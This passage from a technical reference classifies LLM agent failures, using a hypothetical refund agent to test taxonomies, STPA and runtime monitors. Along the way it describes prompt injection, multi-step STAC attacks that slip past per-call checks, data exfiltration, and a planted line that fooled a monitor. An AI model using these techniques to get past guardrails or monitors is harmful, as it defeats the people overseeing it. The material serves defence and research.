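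An investigator could tell these apart by first comparing the running workflow with the version the developers approved. If the two match, the investigator could then check whether each signal the engine received was true. If every signal was true, the fault is probably in the design.

Microsoft's entry for flow manipulation, the AIVSS entry for orchestration and OWASP's Tool Misuse (T2) all require an attacker, so none of them covers a design fault that does harm by accident, as in case C.

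### Does the harm still come through the tools?

Defenders of OWASP's broad category can still object that an attack does nothing until a tool runs. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, the false error message would have had no effect without an agent that could execute code.

That objection fails for harm by omission. When the seller's stop word ends the run, the customer loses $80 because a payment call never happened, and no tool was misused. A reader can find the missing call in the trace only by comparing the trace with the five steps of a proper refund, which is already a check of the workflow.

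The objection is stronger when the attack does end in a harmful call, but even then the tool may be the wrong thing to fix. With the same kind of false report, Triedman and colleagues got systems to open the user's machine to remote control and, in other runs, to send out the user's personal data. An attacker who can steer the order of steps can use any tool the engine can reach. If the shop tightens its payment tool after one such attack, the next could use customer records and email instead. For many of these failures, Bryan and colleagues recommend deterministic controls on the flow, along with limits on tools.

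Limits on tools still matter because they cap the damage even when the attacker controls the engine. They also make a system less useful. Removing the agent that runs code would have defeated the attack on AutoGen but also removed one of the main reasons to use AutoGen.

The objection is hardest to answer in case D, where one model picks every step and the shop has no engine to repair. "Flow manipulation" and "Tool Misuse" then describe the same run, and the shop has to fix the same model and tools whichever label it uses.

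## The case for sorting failures by faulty part and stage, attacked or not

Categories that require an attacker leave out accidents such as the double payment in case C. A reliability engineer would start from the failure itself and treat an attack as one possible cause among several. If the refund agent pays before approval, the shop has to hold the payment until it is approved, whether the cause was a hidden instruction or an ordinary model error. On this view, an incident record should include the faulty part of the system and the stage of the work where the failure occurred.

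### Four labels for each failure

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, work this view out in detail. They give each failure four labels:

- Source: "agentic" if the agent's own avoidable behaviour is mainly responsible, "non-agentic" if outside conditions are, or "mixed".
- Type: one of 65 mechanisms, such as tool misuse or the failure of an external tool.
- Stage: the model's training, interpreting the goal, planning, execution, or writing the final answer.
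- Capability: perception, learning, reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation (monitoring and recovery), or interaction with people and other agents.

Their example is a tool call that fails during execution. If the agent invented an argument, the failure is agentic tool misuse. If the request was valid but the outside service was down, the failure is a non-agentic tool failure at the same stage. The user sees the same error either way, but engineers should look for the cause in different places.

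Case A would be agentic tool misuse during execution if the model had understood what the customer wanted. Case B is a planning failure if the model's plan wrongly put payment first, and an execution failure if the plan was right but the model departed from it. Case C is probably non-agentic, since the engine retried the call. None of these labels depends on whether anyone attacked the shop.

Li and colleagues collected 397 failures from about five years of research papers and 1,196 from 229 GitHub projects. Their GitHub search returned about 7,000 results, which they filtered to 995 problem reports and proposed code changes. Of these, 467 contained a qualifying failure. A language model split those 467 into single faults, and people checked the splits.

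One software engineer labelled the records, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 as a second reviewer. A second person then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On 150 GitHub failures, kappa was a respectable 0.71 for source, 0.69 for stage, 0.67 for capability and 0.65 for type. In a pilot, before the definitions were rewritten, it was only 0.3 to 0.4. A team that adopted the labels without similar practice might do no better than the pilot.

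| Label | Share of GitHub failures | Share of failures in papers |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or API failure (type) | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Tool misuse (type) | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Planning failure (type) | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution (type) | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Self-regulation (capability) | 11.6% | 12.6% |

No label in the table matches orchestration failure as defined here. The two planning types come closest and make up 1.7% of the GitHub failures, but some repeated steps fall under self-regulation, along with other problems of monitoring and recovery. Li and colleagues warn against reading any of the shares as real-world frequencies, because public reports show execution problems more readily than an agent's internal decisions. A payment sent before approval, unlike a broken API, may produce no error message for a developer to paste into a report.

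They also checked whether the labels lead to the right repair. Of the 50 failures they inspected more closely, 17 had a visible fix. Developers fixed all ten non-agentic failures by changing something outside the agent, and four of the seven agentic ones by changing the agent itself. The other three fixes changed configuration, the framework or documentation. This supports the reliability view only weakly, because seventeen cases is very few and the records often included the fix, which could have influenced the label.

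### When several agents share the work

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied groups of agents working together on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They built their taxonomy, MAST, by closely reading 150 traces with expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. They then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

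MAST sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and checking of the finished task for 23.5%. The design group includes disobeying the task's specification, losing the conversation history and repeating steps. Repeated steps alone make up 15.7% of all failures, so agents often take too many steps even with no attacker involved. But the shares differ in a subset of 210 traces in the same paper, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are old.

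Cemri and colleagues looked at how agents coordinate, while Li and colleagues looked largely at what developers reported about working software. When Li and colleagues mapped their failure types onto MAST, 63% of their GitHub failures had no counterpart in it. Coordination failures dominate the first collection and tool failures the second, at least partly because of what each team collected. Neither collection can show whether bad calls or bad sequences are more common in deployed agents.

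MAST may also fit some systems badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in MAST's source systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's categories, including step repetition, depend on agents sharing a process and do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps a private context.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses MAST into four categories and pairs each with a repair. When an agent breaks a constraint, for example, the system names the constraint and the conflicting behaviour, then asks for an alternative that complies. Three annotators agreed on the main category with a kappa of 0.62, lower than in the original MAST study, and all three picked the same faulty step in only 74% of cases.

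### Wrong tools and wrong values

Call errors without an attacker are easier to study experimentally because researchers can insert them. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) took runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use real APIs. They cut each run off partway and added a call that used the wrong tool, left a parameter empty, or gave a parameter the wrong name or value. They then let the agent continue and measured how often it still completed the task.

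| Model | Drop after a wrong tool (points) | Drop after a wrong value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 20 billion parameters | 4.6 | 20.3 |

In eight of the nine models tested, a call with a wrong value did more damage than a call to the wrong tool. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an agent can often notice that it has picked the wrong tool and choose another, but tends to trust the result of a call with a wrong value. In the Qwen family, using a larger model almost eliminated the damage from empty parameters but did little to reduce the damage from wrong values.

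Xiong and colleagues overstate the result somewhat. They write that success falls by more than 12% in most cases of parameter error, but their figures show this in only 8 of 27 cases, none of them with OpenAI's models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the agents used ReAct. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the results don't show how often agents make such errors on their own.

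Later evidence at least shows that malformed calls still happened. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines 900 agent traces and reports recurring problems including malformed tool calls, endless loops, and agents that guess at a database's structure instead of inspecting it.

For the refund agent, a wrong value is case A. The payment service accepts $8,000 and reports success, so the reply gives the model no sign that the amount is wrong. An agent that searches for the wrong city can search again, but once the refund is paid, the shop would have to ask the customer for its money back.

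### Unsafe control actions

Safety engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft and other complex machines, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating such accidents, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for practitioners. As described in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause them.

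In the refund system, the controller is the model or workflow engine that requests the payment. The request is the control action, STPA's term for a command, and the payment service's reply is the feedback. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A seller's stop word ends the run, so the customer gets no refund |
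| Given when harmful | The agent pays $8,000 (case A), or the engine pays a second $80 (case C) |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before approval (case B) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shop raises the credential's limit for one large refund and leaves it raised |

Duration matters for a continuous action such as braking, but a payment happens at once. Depending on how an analyst draws the system, the action could instead be the engine's retrying, which went on too long in case C.

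STPA handles a missing payment the same way as a wrong one, which a taxonomy of tool misuse can't easily do. But it classes cases A and C alike as payments given when harmful, so it doesn't separate tool misuse from orchestration failure until the analyst looks for causes. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) includes missing feedback and a controller's incorrect picture of the process among the possible causes. In case C, the lost reply left the engine treating a completed payment as a failed one. In case A, the feedback may have been perfect and the model's choice of amount wrong. The possible causes also include wrong information from outside, such as an approval that was forged or produced by a software bug.

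The use of STPA on advanced AI is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) goes through the four kinds of unsafe action for a safety-analysis tool built on a language model. One hazard it identifies is much like case B: a report is emailed while validation errors are unresolved.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method directly to agents' tool calls. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals why. Nobody attacked the agent, and both the calendar change and the email were part of its job.

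Doshi and colleagues first identify the people affected and what each of them could lose, then ask which behaviour could cause that loss. They turn the answers into rules that software can check. One rule bars an email from including data that is private to anyone other than its recipient. Another covers order and number, requiring the agent to send every attendee exactly one email after each change to an event. Depending on the rule, the software blocks an action, requires it, allows it freely or asks the user to confirm. A similar rule for refunds could require each approval to lead to exactly one payment.

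Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that checks every possible trace of a formal model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found traces that leaked private data, but it found none once they added the rules. The agent could still reschedule meetings with the rules in place. The result holds for the model, which assumes that every piece of data carries a correct privacy label. They had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls, and they accept that their guarantees may make an agent somewhat less autonomous and useful.

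### An attacker needs only one success

Security teams have good reason to distrust a ranking of failures by frequency, because an attacker looks for a useful fault and exploits it repeatedly, while customers encounter faults at random. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need only one successful attempt and can tailor attacks to a particular defence.

Suppose an attempt to make the agent pay without approval succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

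1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of success, and one who sends 5,000 has a 99% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer messages. A fault that makes up 0.7% of bug reports could therefore cause most of a shop's fraud losses.

In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues planted text in a tool's response to try to make the agent give away the user's data. The attack worked on GPT-4o 86% of the time, yet the model's task completion fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%. An inserted wrong tool call had lowered it by 1.9 points. Anyone who watched only completion rates would have rated the data theft about as serious as a wrong tool call that the agent usually corrected.

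Defenders of the reliability view can answer that they don't need frequencies. An analyst using STPA lists payment before approval as unsafe without estimating how likely it is, and a rule that blocks the payment works the same way after an honest mistake as it does after a thousand malicious messages. Doshi and colleagues make this case for firm rules over filters that catch most attacks but not all.

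This resolves the complaint about frequencies, but the claim that both causes need the same repair is only partly true. To prevent an accidental early payment, the engine only has to check that an approval exists. An attacker may forge the approval, so the shop also has to make sure that it came from the approver. After a bug, the shop can correct the code and repay whoever lost money, but after an attack it also has to find out what else the attacker reached and replace any stolen credentials. The shop can choose the basic repair from the faulty part and stage alone, but it should still note in the incident record whether there was an attack.

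### Sorting by where the threat comes from

In their survey of agent security research, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) classify threats first by origin. "Endogenous" threats come from flaws in the agent itself, "exogenous" threats come from attackers, and "interaction" threats come from the agent's exchanges with its surroundings, tools or other agents.

Their scheme splits failures of order into endogenous threats, where the agent reasons badly and runs steps in the wrong order or leaves one out, and exogenous threats, where an attacker's hidden text changes the order. Case B could be either, and the two traces might be identical, so an investigator couldn't classify the early payment without finding out why the model made it. The shop could require approval before payment without waiting for that explanation.

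Xu and colleagues separate attacks from accidents when steps run in the wrong order, but not when a tool call is wrong. They group malicious tool descriptions, mismatched parameter types and excessive permissions under interaction threats, although only the malicious descriptions require an attacker.

Xu and colleagues partly make up for this with a second layer of six underlying mechanisms, and advise readers to identify the mechanism before the origin. One mechanism is the extra power an agent gains from its tools, which they give as the main cause of both endogenous execution faults and tool-calling failures. The shop's $10,000 credential is an example, and a lower limit would help whatever the origin. However, the two versions of case B still fall under different mechanisms. Xu and colleagues trace prompt injection to the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and poor reasoning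 to small errors that build up over many steps. Fixing these causes takes different work on the model, even though the same approval check would stop both payments.

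## Whether checks on single calls can catch a wrong sequence

No approval check based on payments alone can stop both versions of case B, as a short proof shows.

### A rule with no memory

Take a call-level control in its purest form: a rule *p* that receives one call, with its tool, arguments and identity, and either allows or refuses it. The rule can be as elaborate as the shop likes. It can compare the amount with the price of the order, or an email address with the one on file, as long as those facts stay the same throughout the run. Let *A* be the set of calls that *p* allows. A trace *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ passes if *p* allows every call in it:

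*p*(*c*₁) = *p*(*c*₂) = … = *p*(*c*ₙ) = allow

The traces that pass are therefore all the finite sequences of calls from *A*. Reordering, repeating or removing calls in a passing trace never makes it fail, because none of these changes adds a call from outside *A*.

Suppose the shop wants *p* to enforce "approve before pay". To let the proper refund through, *p* must allow both the approval and the $80 payment. But then *p* also allows case B, which is the same trace with those two calls swapped. The shop could make *p* refuse the payment, but that would block proper refunds too. A more complex *p* doesn't help, because the proof assumes only that *p* checks each call by itself.

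Five different steps have 5! = 120 possible orders. If *p* allows the proper refund, all 120 pass, though the shop intended only one. The payment comes before the approval in 60 of them. If steps may also be missing, all 326 traces without repeats pass, including the empty one. If steps can repeat, the number of passing traces is unlimited. The double payment in case C passes, and so would any further payments.

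Some of these traces could never occur, perhaps because the agent needs the result of the look-up to fill in the payment's arguments. A shop can use this kind of dependency to enforce the order of calls. Suppose the approval system issues a signed approval number for each refund, and *p* requires a valid one among the payment's arguments. The rule still has no memory and would accept the swapped trace, but the agent can't produce that trace because it has no number to enter until the refund is approved. The number stays valid after it is used, however, so the engine in case C could still pay twice with it unless the payment service records which numbers it has already accepted.

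A memoryless rule can also stop a harmful sequence by refusing one of its calls. In case D, a ban on email to outside addresses would stop the theft of customer records, but it would also block the notification to the customer, whose address is outside too. Refusing a call works well only when no proper run needs it, so this approach does not suit refunds, which always need both the approval and the payment.

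### Letting the rule read a flag

In practice, few shops would base the payment rule on the call alone. The shop can store an "approved" flag with each order, have the approval step set it, and let the payment rule read it. The rule still examines one call at a time, but it refuses the early payment in case B. The proof does not cover this rule, because it assumed that *p* always gives the same answer to the same call, and here the answer changes when an earlier step sets the flag.

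*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a standard way to describe such checks, the security automaton. This is a state machine, like the one in *StateFlow*, but it monitors a system instead of running it. If the system attempts a step for which the automaton has no transition, the automaton stops the system. Schneider's simplest example has two states and bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file.

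The automaton for a refund can be drawn as three circles labelled *waiting*, *approved* and *paid*. The run starts in *waiting*. An arrow labelled "approve" leads from *waiting* to *approved*, and one labelled "pay" leads from *approved* to *paid*. *Waiting* and *paid* have no arrow for "pay". All remaining calls, including a repeated approval, loop back to the circle they started from. In case B the agent tries to pay while the automaton is in *waiting*, so the monitor refuses. In case C the first payment moves the automaton to *paid*, so the monitor refuses the second. This automaton does not restrict the other steps. One with a separate circle for each stage of the refund could reject 119 of the 120 orderings.

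In Case C, the outcome also depends on when the automaton moves to *paid*. If it moves when the request goes out, it blocks the duplicate, but it also blocks the retry of a payment that failed. If it moves only when the payment service confirms, the lost reply leaves it in *approved* and the second $80 goes through. The automaton records only the shop's requests and the replies the shop received, which may not match what happened to the money. The payment service therefore has to check the idempotency key, because it has the record of actual payments.

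Schneider's method also works only if the monitor receives every relevant step, can stop the run, and keeps its state where the system it watches cannot change it. In the shop, the agent must therefore have no way to set the "approved" flag itself. The label "pay" must also cover every way of paying. If the agent can issue gift vouchers through another tool, an automaton that watches only the payment tool will miss them.

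It is therefore more useful to classify checks by whether they use information from earlier in the run than by where they are installed. A rule attached to the payment tool is stateful if it reads the flag, while a supervisor that reviews every call in a workflow is memoryless if it reviews each one separately. Under the definitions used here, the payment rule that reads the flag is a workflow-level control, even though a developer would install it on a single tool.

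Many existing guardrails are memoryless. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes several that list what is forbidden but don't record how far the task has progressed. Some systems do enforce a permitted order of calls, such as those described in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025).

### What a monitor can't enforce by stopping a run

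Even with memory, a monitor can't enforce every rule about sequences. Schneider proved that monitors that watch a system step by step and can intervene only by halting the run can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, every run that breaks such a rule does so within a finite number of steps, and no continuation can repair it. "No payment before approval" is a safety property, because once the agent has paid early, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable. The monitor can enforce this rule by halting the run just before the early payment.

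Halting a run cannot enforce the rule "Every refund is eventually notified." Suppose the agent has paid a refund and then made forty other calls without telling the customer. The next call could still be the notification, so the run hasn't yet broken the rule, and halting it would guarantee that the customer is never told. Rules that something good must eventually happen are called *liveness properties*. In Schneider's online commerce example, an automaton can bar a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

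Adding a deadline can turn such a rule into a safety property, though that may not help the customer. If the agent must notify her within ten calls of paying, a monitor can halt the run when nine calls have passed without a notification and the tenth would be something else. The agent then never breaks the rule, but the customer still gets no message. A one-hour deadline is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the agent, because time keeps passing after the agent stops.

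The same limit applies to missing steps. In the earlier example, a seller's stop word ended the refund after the look-up. The trace matches the first step of a proper refund, so a halting monitor that permits proper refunds must permit it too. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien, because an attacker who persuades the agent to stop working doesn't cause a forbidden call.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor gains if it can suppress or insert steps as well as halt. In one of their examples, each passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. A monitor that can only halt has no good choice when someone boards without having shown a ticket, because she may or may not show one later. A monitor that can insert steps shows the ticket to the driver for her, and if she shows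 it again later, this does no harm.

Ligatti and colleagues require that the monitor's output obey the policy, and that the monitor not change the meaning of runs that already obey it. In the strictest version, the monitor must pass on each step of a compliant run unchanged as it arrives. They prove that under this version, if the system could produce any sequence of steps, a monitor that can insert and suppress steps has no advantage over one that can only halt the run. In such systems, inserting and suppressing steps helps only if some different sequences count as equivalent, such as showing the ticket once and showing it twice.

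For the refund shop, that means asking whether an extra step would do any harm. The monitor could send a notification itself after each payment, since a duplicate email does little harm. It couldn't safely make a missing payment, because if the agent was merely slow, the shop would pay the $80 twice, as in case C. It also shouldn't insert a missing approval, because that would forge the approver's decision. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor may lack a key or password that the missing step requires.

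### Why case D is harder

The rule "no email to an outsider after reading customer records" would stop the theft of records in case D, but it would also stop every proper refund, because the look-up reads a customer's record and the notification goes to an outsider. The rule is Schneider's two-state automaton with new labels. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses a very similar rule as an example of a *trace property*, one that can be checked on each trace by itself.

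The shop wants outsiders to learn nothing about other customers, but no single trace can show whether this holds. Suppose the agent sends an outsider one of two messages, "we have received your request" or "we are reviewing your request". If it would have sent the same message whatever the records contained, the recipient has learned nothing about them. If the wording depended on whether another customer had placed a large order, the recipient may have learned that she had. The trace could be identical in both cases, because they differ in what the agent would have written if the records had been different.

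Clarkson and Schneider make this precise with sets. Let *T* be the set of all traces a system can produce. A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*, which can be tested one trace at a time. A *hyperproperty* is a set *H* of acceptable sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*, which depends on all the traces together. Their main example is noninterference, a policy under which the commands of users with access to secrets must have no effect on what other users observe. Judging one trace requires knowing whether the system could also produce a trace without those commands that looks the same to the other users. A monitor that watches a single run doesn't have that information, even if it records the whole run.

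It can still enforce a cruder rule. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, which rules out such flow but can also block harmless runs. The shop could allow email only to the address on the order, and only from a fixed template that the email tool fills with that order's details. This would stop the bulk theft even if the attacker is the customer and so controls the permitted address, but the agent could no longer write personal replies. Tiffany and colleagues note that a compromised agent could still leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

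The shop can apply this email rule without a record of earlier calls, because the order's details don't change during the run. Stopping Case D at the email tool may take less work than checking the whole sequence, even though the attack appears to call for a sequence check.

### Harmful runs that look normal at each step

The proof doesn't show how often agents carry out harmful sequences. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 483 cases in which an attacker, acting as the agent's user, leads it through two to six tool calls. Every call except the last is harmless by itself. In their illustration, the agent compresses an important document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all archives to free up disk space, leaving no copy of the document.

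The attacked agents were built on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1. By its third turn, the attack had succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for seven of the eight models. The agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

Defences written into the agent's instructions helped only a little.

| Defence on GPT-4.1 | Attack success, first turn | Attack success, third turn |
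|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield, guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The second defence told the model to consider the whole conversation, so asking a model to consider the sequence is much weaker than enforcing a rule about it.

These results are weaker evidence against call-level controls than they may seem. Li and colleagues tested whether models would recognise the danger and refuse, but they didn't put a rule or a monitor between the model and its tools. A ban on bulk deletion would have stopped their example without any memory of earlier calls, though it would also have blocked legitimate clean-ups. The attack also didn't depend entirely on the earlier steps. On 390 of the cases, requesting only the last step succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, so the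 earlier steps added about 22 percentage points.

The main tests also favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the tools and data. A smaller test used real file and browser tools and gave the attacker no such knowledge. Prepared chains then succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of attempts, and improvised attacks in 12.5%. GPT-4.1 also helped write the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Each figure comes from a single run, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

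Microsoft's red team reported a similar pattern in deployed systems in June 2026. Attackers did well by planting misleading material early in a session or by escalating in small steps. No individual step was clearly abnormal, so detecting the attack required analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems lacked. The finding suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulated tests, but Microsoft published no success rates with it, so it doesn't show how common such runs are.

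### How much a stateful check gains

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor that reads each run's history. Its rules required approval before certain risky actions, such as payments, deletions and data exports. The monitor flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

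The false alarms occurred because the traces contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. Without a recorded approval, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment, just as "no payment" would. With so few approvals recorded, the monitor's rules behaved like *p*. Better record-keeping wouldn't have helped with AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything.

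The monitor did better when the traces contained useful history. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues then flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, which caught 70% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, so this was a drop from 11 false alarms to 6. But across 700 harmless runs from all the models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

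That history also has to be trustworthy. In another test, a single planted line made the attacker's account look like a known payee in 94% of the flagged banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by having the monitor trust only answers to look-ups the agent had made, which did not reduce detection. The fix would not help if the attacker had compromised the look-up tool.

Tiffany and colleagues compared their stateful policies with simple lists of permitted tools, assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. On AgentDojo, the stateful policies blocked 93% to 95% of attacks and the lists blocked 83% to 87%. On the full set of Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the stateful policies blocked 64.6% and the lists blocked 32.4%.

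Memory may not account for all of this large gain, because the lists also ignored arguments. A list that permits the payment tool permits a payment of $8,000 to anyone, but a rule without memory could catch some of those payments by checking the amount and the payee. The banking comparison has a similar weakness, since its broader rule flagged every transfer regardless of the recipient. A fixed list of known payees might have done about as well as the monitor's memory.

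To measure how much memory of earlier calls adds, researchers would need to compare three set-ups on the same tasks and models: a list of permitted tools, the best available rule on arguments without memory, and that same rule with memory. The difference between the last two would be the gain from memory. The researchers would have to run the agents live, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, which a replay can't show. They would also need to count the legitimate refunds each set-up blocks, as well as the attacks and accidents it stops.

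The traces would need to record approvals, times and the system's state before and after each call. Kekatos and colleagues found no real timestamps or structured records of state in any of the three attack benchmarks they examined. They did find approvals in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so they suggest combining its style of conversation with AgentDojo's attack labels.

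The tests should include accidents like cases B and C as well as attacks. We already know from the proof that the memoryless rule can stop the second $80 payment in case C only by stopping the first one too.

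## How to classify a failure when the model itself chooses the order

Suppose the shop has no workflow engine, and a model picks each step of the refund as it goes. It pays the correct $80 before approval, as in case B. This looks like an orchestration failure because the payment comes too early. But it also looks like tool misuse, because the model picks the payment tool when it should pick the approval tool. Both labels seem to describe the same decision.

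### One decision, two labels

One view is that the distinction between tool misuse and orchestration failure has no practical use in this case. In a simple loop, only the model chooses the order of tool calls, so a developer who wants better decisions has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, whichever label is right.

Research on failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, gives this view some support. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run after a correct action replaces what agent *i* did at step *t*. The error is decisive when

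*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

Everything before step *t* stays the same, and later actions adjust to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In case B the early payment is decisive, because if an approval had replaced it, the rest of the refund could have gone ahead properly. In case A the $8,000 payment is decisive. In both cases the definition gives an agent and a step, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong amount from a wrong order.

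The other view is that the distinction still helps in choosing a repair. The same model made both mistakes, but the shop needs a separate repair for each. It can check amounts to stop case A and hold payments until they're approved to stop case B, without having to improve the model's decisions.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats planning, orchestration and tool use as separate components even within a single agent, such as the coding agent SWE-Agent. This separation makes sense where a program gives each component its own prompt or code. In a bare loop, the components are only names for different things the same model did, and nobody can replace one and keep the others. The distinction between tool misuse and orchestration failure then has to depend on what would repair the failure.

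### A counterfactual test

The following test is this reference's own proposal, not an established method. An investigator takes the trace of a harmful run and answers two questions:

1. Would the harm disappear if one call had a different tool or different arguments, and every other call stayed the same?
2. Would the harm disappear if every call kept its tool and arguments, but the steps ran in the intended order and number?

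The failure is tool misuse if only question 1 gets a yes, and orchestration failure if only question 2 does. In question 1 the later calls stay fixed, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' definition. If they could change, a single correction could also repair the order, as it did in case B above.

For the test to work, the corrected run must still give the customer the right refund. Otherwise, blocking every payment would count as a correction. The investigator must also be able to work out the correction in question 1 from the call and the facts of the task, without the rest of the trace. Without this second condition, case C would get a yes to both questions instead of only to question 2, because reusing the first payment's idempotency key for the second payment would have prevented the duplicate. The condition rules out that correction because the investigator would have to look at the first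 payment to know the key.

| Case | Does correcting one call help? | Does correcting the order or number help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays $8,000 | Yes, pay $80 | No, the five steps already ran in order, once each | Tool misuse |
| B: pays before approval | No, the payment is right by itself | Yes, approve first | Orchestration failure |
| C: pays $80 twice | No, each payment is right by itself | Yes, pay once | Orchestration failure |
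| D: emails out customer records | Yes, send the email to someone inside the shop | Yes, leave the email out | Either |

For case D, the answer to both questions is yes. Sending the email to a colleague would have kept the records inside the shop. Sending it to the customer would not have, because it contained other people's data. Leaving out the email would also have worked, since no refund requires one. OWASP's Tool Misuse category matches the first fix, and Microsoft's flow manipulation, which includes added steps, matches the second. Because either fix would have worked, people can agree on every fact of case D and still classify it differently.

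A yes to question 2 is useful only if there was an intended sequence. The refund task has one, even if it is only five lines in the model's instructions. When an agent researches a market without an intended sequence, any harmful call it didn't need counts as an extra step, so the answer is almost always yes. If nobody has set an order or a limit on the number of steps, tool misuse is the better label because there is no sequence to restore.

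For some failures, the answer to both questions is no. If the agent pays $8,000, which is the wrong amount, before the payment is approved, the shop has to correct both the amount and the order, because correcting only one leaves the other error in place.

The test also doesn't show what was at fault. If the order record wrongly listed a price of $8,000 and the model copied it accurately, changing the amount would still remove the harm.

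### Two incidents from July 2025

The Amazon Q and Replit incidents, which OWASP's threat guide files under Supply Chain Compromise, give the test two real cases.

In the Amazon case, an attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the public repository for the Amazon Q extension, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025). An automatic process then included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS's first notice, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), mentioned only an attempted change. Its fuller bulletin confirms that the code reached users but says a syntax error stopped it from running. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code would have called Amazon Q's command-line program as soon as the extension started. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands were meant to delete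 users' files and cloud resources.

Supply chain is the right label for what happened. The agent deleted nothing, so there was no harm to apply the test to, and AWS fixed the problem by replacing the stolen credentials, removing the code and publishing a clean version. Had the code run, tool misuse would have fitted the deletions, because each would have been wrong by itself, whatever the order. But this is a guess, since nobody knows which calls the model would have made or whether it would have refused.

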